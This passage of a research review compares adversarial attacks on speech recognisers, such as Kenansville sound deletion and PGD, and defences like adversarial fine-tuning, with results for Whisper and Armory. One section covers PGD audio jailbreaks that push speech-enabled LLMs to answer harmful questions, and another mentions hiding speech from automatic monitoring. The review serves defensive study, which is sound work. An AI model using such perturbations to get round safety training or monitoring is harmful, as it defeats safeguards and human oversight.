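In a laboratory test, exhaustive checking may be simpler. A three-second recording has about 24,000 distinct frequencies, so the Fourier version of Kenansville can produce only about 24,000 results when applied to the whole recording. A researcher could run a model without random layers on every result within a chosen distortion limit, using fewer evaluations than the 100,000 noisy copies allowed for one certificate. This would show exactly which test recordings the attack can defeat, whereas a search might miss some.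 It would not certify recordings received by a deployed system, because the system does not have the original recording that the attacker altered.

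## Do the findings hold for speech recognition and large speech models?

Adversarial training also protects speech recognisers against gradient attacks, but no published study appears to have run Kenansville against an adversarially trained recogniser. On ordinary recognisers, Kenansville does much less harm than PGD when researchers limit how much sound it can delete.

Researchers score speech recognisers by word error rate (WER), the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. WER can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

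### Kenansville with a limit on deletion

Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared several attacks on seven recognisers, all trained on LibriSpeech and tested on its "clean" test set. Four of the models combine an LSTM or Transformer network with either CTC or encoder-decoder output. CTC models assign a symbol to every frame, while encoder-decoder models produce the transcript one piece at a time. The other three are versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network first trained on speech without transcripts.

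| Recogniser | WER without attack | WER under genetic attack, about 20 dB |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 25.49% |
| LSTM, CTC | 6.15% | 24.27% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.88% | 20.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.27% | 13.19% |
| wav2vec 2.0, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.53% | 16.63% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, 960 hours | 2.85% | 11.08% |

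For the Kenansville attack, they used the Fourier version and plotted WER against SNR. At SNRs above 20 dB, where the deleted sound has less than 1% of the speech's power, the attack did not raise WER significantly. Below 20 dB, they found the damage to the audio easy to hear.

PGD needs a far smaller change than deletion does. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), a second paper by the same researchers, reports that PGD at 40 dB raised a Transformer recogniser's WER from 2.4% to 63.2%. That change has a hundredth of the power of a deletion at 20 dB.

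The genetic attack in the table, like FAKEBOB, is a black-box attack. It keeps a population of candidate perturbations and uses the model's loss to select the best ones. It raised WER by only about 7 to 20 points, whereas FAKEBOB reduced the ordinary AudioNet's accuracy almost to zero. The genetic attack was designed for a task with ten possible keywords, so it may be too weak for full sentences. These results don't show whether adversarial training would protect a recogniser against a stronger query-based attack.

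### Why the Kenansville results differ

Olivier and Raj suggest that Kenansville had so little effect because LibriSpeech's clean test set has better recordings than the examples released with the original attack. The attack may work best on speech that is already hard for a recogniser to transcribe. They did not test this explanation, but repeating the measurement on LibriSpeech's harder test set would be a simple check.

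Recording quality cannot explain the AudioNet result, because Chen and colleagues also used LibriSpeech. But their experiment differed in other ways:

| | Chen and colleagues | Abdullah and colleagues, 2019 | Olivier and Raj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the speaker | Mostly recognise single words or words in sentences | Transcribe sentences |
| Kenansville version | SSA | Fourier and SSA | Fourier |
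| Recordings | LibriSpeech | Common words, TIMIT | LibriSpeech |
| Limit on distortion | None | Mean squared error of a GSM call | Fixed SNR |

The original single-word tests allowed far more distortion than Olivier and Raj did. In those tests, accuracy under the SSA version fell to 50% or lower before the mean squared error reached 0.01. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1, an SNR of 20 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of only 0.0001. Some of the original successes therefore came at distortions that Olivier and Raj would have considered too audible. The two teams also judged the audio by different standards, one based on whether people can hear the damage and the other on whether they can still understand the words.

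Scoring also differs, because a speaker model's single answer per recording is either right or wrong, while a recogniser gets partial credit for a sentence with one wrong word. If errors were independent, 88% of 20-word sentences would contain at least one error at a WER of 10%. An attack can therefore make most transcripts imperfect while the WER stays low.

These studies' findings are compatible. Kenansville can defeat AudioNet when there is no limit on how much it deletes, and its Fourier version can be ineffective against recognisers at 20 dB.

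### What the GARD programme tested

DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up the GARD programme to develop defences against broad categories of attacks. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes Armory, a public testbed that the programme's researchers built for repeatable evaluations. Armory's *Scenarios* lists Kenansville as one of the baseline attacks for speech recognition and limits attacks to signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. The baseline defence is MP3 compression rather than adversarial training.

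Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives these error rates for DeepSpeech 2, which had a WER of 10% on unaltered speech, or 13% with MP3 compression:

| SNR | Kenansville | Kenansville with MP3 | PGD | PGD with MP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 27% | 36% | 46% | 53% |
| 30 dB | 11% | 17% | 46% | 50% |
| 40 dB | 10% | 13% | 33% | 36% |

The Kenansville attack had almost no effect at 30 dB, which agrees with the results of Olivier and Raj. At 20 dB it considerably harmed this older recogniser's performance, and the MP3 compression used as a defence harmed it further. Compression worsened results by three points on unaltered speech but by nine points after Kenansville at 20 dB, probably because it removes detail from speech that has already lost some.

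The PGD column probably understates the damage a gradient attack can do. WER was 46% at both 20 and 30 dB, although a well-run attack should do more damage when it is allowed a larger change. When the attacker instead pushed the model towards a random wrong sentence, WER against the true transcript was 103% at 20 dB.

A model that resists Kenansville at 30 dB may still be vulnerable to other signal-processing attacks. Abdullah and colleagues report that examples of Yeehaw Junction, the stronger attack for audio CAPTCHAs, transferred from Microsoft Azure's recogniser to Google's 93% of the time, to IBM's 97% and to Wit's 81%. Examples from those three transferred to Azure only 31% to 54% of the time.

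### Why recognisers are harder to train adversarially

AudioNet's training loss depends on the probability of one correct name. A recogniser's loss has to cover a whole sequence, and CTC models must also allow for different timings. Their loss is

L = −log Σ over π ∈ A(y) [ Πₜ p(πₜ | x) ]

where p(πₜ | x) is the probability of symbol πₜ at frame t, and A(y) is the set of frame-by-frame sequences that reduce to the transcript y when the software merges repeated symbols and drops blanks. For the word "at" in three frames, there are five such sequences: aat, att, a–t, –at and at–. An attack that makes one of them unlikely may leave another intact.

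Encoder-decoder models have a different complication. Developers usually train them to predict each piece of text from the recording and the correct preceding text:

L = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

In use, the model's predictions depend on its own earlier output, so one mistake can lead to many more. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that attacks on Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder recogniser, cause repetition loops or fluent text unrelated to the speech. Whisper's WER reached 164.2% on Arabic. CTC models instead mostly substitute or drop words, because each frame produces its own output. An attack that raises the training loss may therefore miss the perturbations that do the most damage in use, and adversarial training would miss them too.

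Some training choices also make attacks look weaker than they are. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, tested a Transformer trained with label smoothing, which discourages the model from giving any symbol a probability near 1. With a budget of 0.01, single-step FGSM raised its WER to 65.3%, while seven-step PGD raised it to only 22.6%. Without label smoothing, the figures were 22.2% for FGSM and 58.6% for PGD. When one step does more harm than seven, it suggests that the gradients are misleading, so the model's apparent resistance to PGD was probably not real robustness.

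Computing time is another obstacle to adversarial training. Olivier and Raj needed about two minutes on one A100 graphics processor to run 200 PGD steps against Whisper medium for a typical recording. At that speed, running ten steps on each of LibriSpeech's roughly 280,000 training recordings would take about 19 days for a single pass, although processing recordings in batches would shorten this. Żelasko and colleagues evaluated only 100 recordings because of the computation required. They chose to clean the input instead, partly because adversarial training can fail against attacks it did not cover.

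Adding ordinary noise to the training data takes much less computation than adversarial training. *Comparative Study on Noise-Augmented Training and its Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer, 2024) compared four recogniser architectures trained with and without background noise, reverberation and speed changes. Noise made the models slightly more resistant to adversarial examples.

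### Results for an adversarially trained recogniser

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning* (2022), Joshi, Kataria and colleagues avoided training from scratch, which they say leads to convergence problems in recognisers. Instead, they fine-tuned an already trained Conformer model on seven-step PGD examples with random budgets from 0.0001 to 0.02. In another version, they placed a denoising network in front of the recogniser and fine-tuned only the denoiser against attacks on the whole system.

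Every defence in the table also adds a little random noise to the input. The attacks were meant to make the system transcribe a sentence chosen by the attacker. The figures are WER measured against the words actually spoken in 100 recordings.

| System | No attack | PGD, 7 steps, budget 0.001 | PGD, 7 steps, budget 0.01 | PGD, 500 steps, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4.5% | 25.9% | 63.6% | 97.8% |
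| Noise only | 4.7% | 10.5% | 65.7% | 101.4% |
| Ordinary denoiser | 5.0% | 5.9% | 40.6% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned recogniser | 4.7% | 5.9% | 40.4% | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuned denoiser | 5.6% | 6.4% | 10.3% | 25.4% |

Fine-tuning did little harm to recognition of unaltered speech and almost removed the effect of small perturbations. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, the longer attack was much more harmful. Two defences had seemed equally effective against the seven-step attack, but under the longer one the ordinary denoiser failed almost completely, while the fine-tuned recogniser kept some protection. AudioNet lost only about four points of accuracy when PGD went from ten to 100 steps, so testing with too few steps appears to be a bigger problem for speech recognisers.

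Protection again depended on the attack budget. At 0.1, five times the largest budget used in training, the fine-tuned recogniser had a WER of 93.7% under seven-step PGD, compared with 95.7% without a defence. Joshi and colleagues, whose work GARD funded, tested only FGSM and PGD.

### Does scale help?

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, far more than the recognisers above, but without adversarial training. Olivier and Raj attacked it on 75 LibriSpeech recordings and compared PGD with white noise as powerful as the speech (0 dB).

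| Model | Parameters | No attack | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1.55 billion | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

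Whisper small was trained on more speech than the LibriSpeech Transformer, which made it much more robust to white noise but left it just as vulnerable to PGD. Larger Whisper models made fewer errors under PGD, but part of this gain may be because the attack ran for 200 steps on every model and may have needed more on the larger ones. Even on Whisper large, PGD caused about as many errors as white noise with 10,000 times the power.

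*Beyond Waveform Robustness* has the most relevant recent results for an adversarially trained Whisper. It tested four forms of adversarial training on Whisper small. The table gives WER on LibriSpeech for the form that uses ordinary cross-entropy loss.

| Attack | Undefended | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 5.72% |
| PGD | 61.06% | 8.69% |
| MI-FGSM, with momentum | 77.65% | 16.20% |
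| VMI-FGSM, with averaged gradients | 78.84% | 30.29% |
| Muting Whisper, a short sound before the speech | 99.52% | 6.11% |
| Feature attack | 75.43% | 71.26% |

The attackers made every example on the undefended model and never attacked the adversarially trained one directly. The low error rates therefore show that those examples transferred poorly, and a direct attack would probably do more harm. The defence still failed against the feature attack, which was made without any knowledge of it.

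The feature attack alters a neural network's internal description of the speech and then uses a vocoder to generate a new waveform. When the researchers removed the attack's objective, the word error rate (WER) was only 6.6%, so the vocoder alone does not explain the attack's effect. People transcribed the altered speech with a WER of 5.47%.

This finding helps explain the different results for FAKEBOB and Kenansville. Adversarial training failed against the feature attack, which follows gradients, as PGD does, but does not require the new waveform to stay close to the original. That fits the view that protection depends more on which changes the training covered than on how the attacker finds them.

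### Audio-language models

An audio-language model answers spoken questions instead of transcribing them. An attacker may want it to answer a harmful question that it would normally refuse. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025) trained two such models to resist these attacks, using the language models FLAN-T5-large (800 million parameters) and FLAN-T5-XL (3 billion).

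Training alternated between two tasks. In one, the model learned to refuse harmful spoken questions even when PGD had altered them to elicit agreement. In the other, it learned to answer harmless questions. The training data consisted of four hours of harmful speech and up to 150 hours of harmless speech, all synthetic.

Under 50 steps of PGD, the larger model gave a safe response to 71.2% of harmful questions, compared with 48.5% after ordinary safety training and 12.1% with neither. For the smaller model, the best result was 33.3%, compared with 7.6% after ordinary safety training.

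When the researchers cut the harmless speech from 160,000 examples to 25,000, the larger model's safety rate under attack fell to 18.2%, well below the rate with ordinary safety training.

These rates are approximate because the test had only 66 questions and another language model judged the answers. In a check against human judgements, that model caught 65% of the unsafe responses, so the true safety rates are probably lower.

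Alexos and colleagues trained and tested with PGD, so their results do not show whether the protection works against other kinds of attack. Deleting sound would be a poor way to elicit a particular answer. It is a more plausible threat when any misunderstanding helps the attacker, such as someone trying to hide speech from automatic monitoring.

### The missing deletion test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adversarially trained a Whisper-type recogniser or an audio-language model and then tested it on recordings with spectral components removed. In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues expected adversarial training to be at most a partial defence against Kenansville, but they did not test this on a full recogniser.

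The closest recent evidence is a low-pass filter test in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*. Filtering unattacked LibriSpeech recordings raised Whisper small's WER from 4.75% to 6.45%, and on Mandarin recordings the character error rate rose from 6.29% to 10.03%. Unlike the Kenansville attack, the filter does not adapt to each recording, so these small increases are weak evidence of the attack's effect.

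Many of the tools for a proper test already exist. Armory can run Kenansville at fixed SNRs, and researchers have fine-tuned both a Conformer and Whisper small on adversarial examples. Running both versions of Kenansville on each model before and after fine-tuning, at 10, 15 and 20 dB, would show whether the fine-tuning changes the error rate. The test needs the lower SNRs because many ordinary recognisers already withstand the Fourier version at 20 dB, which leaves little room to measure an improvement.
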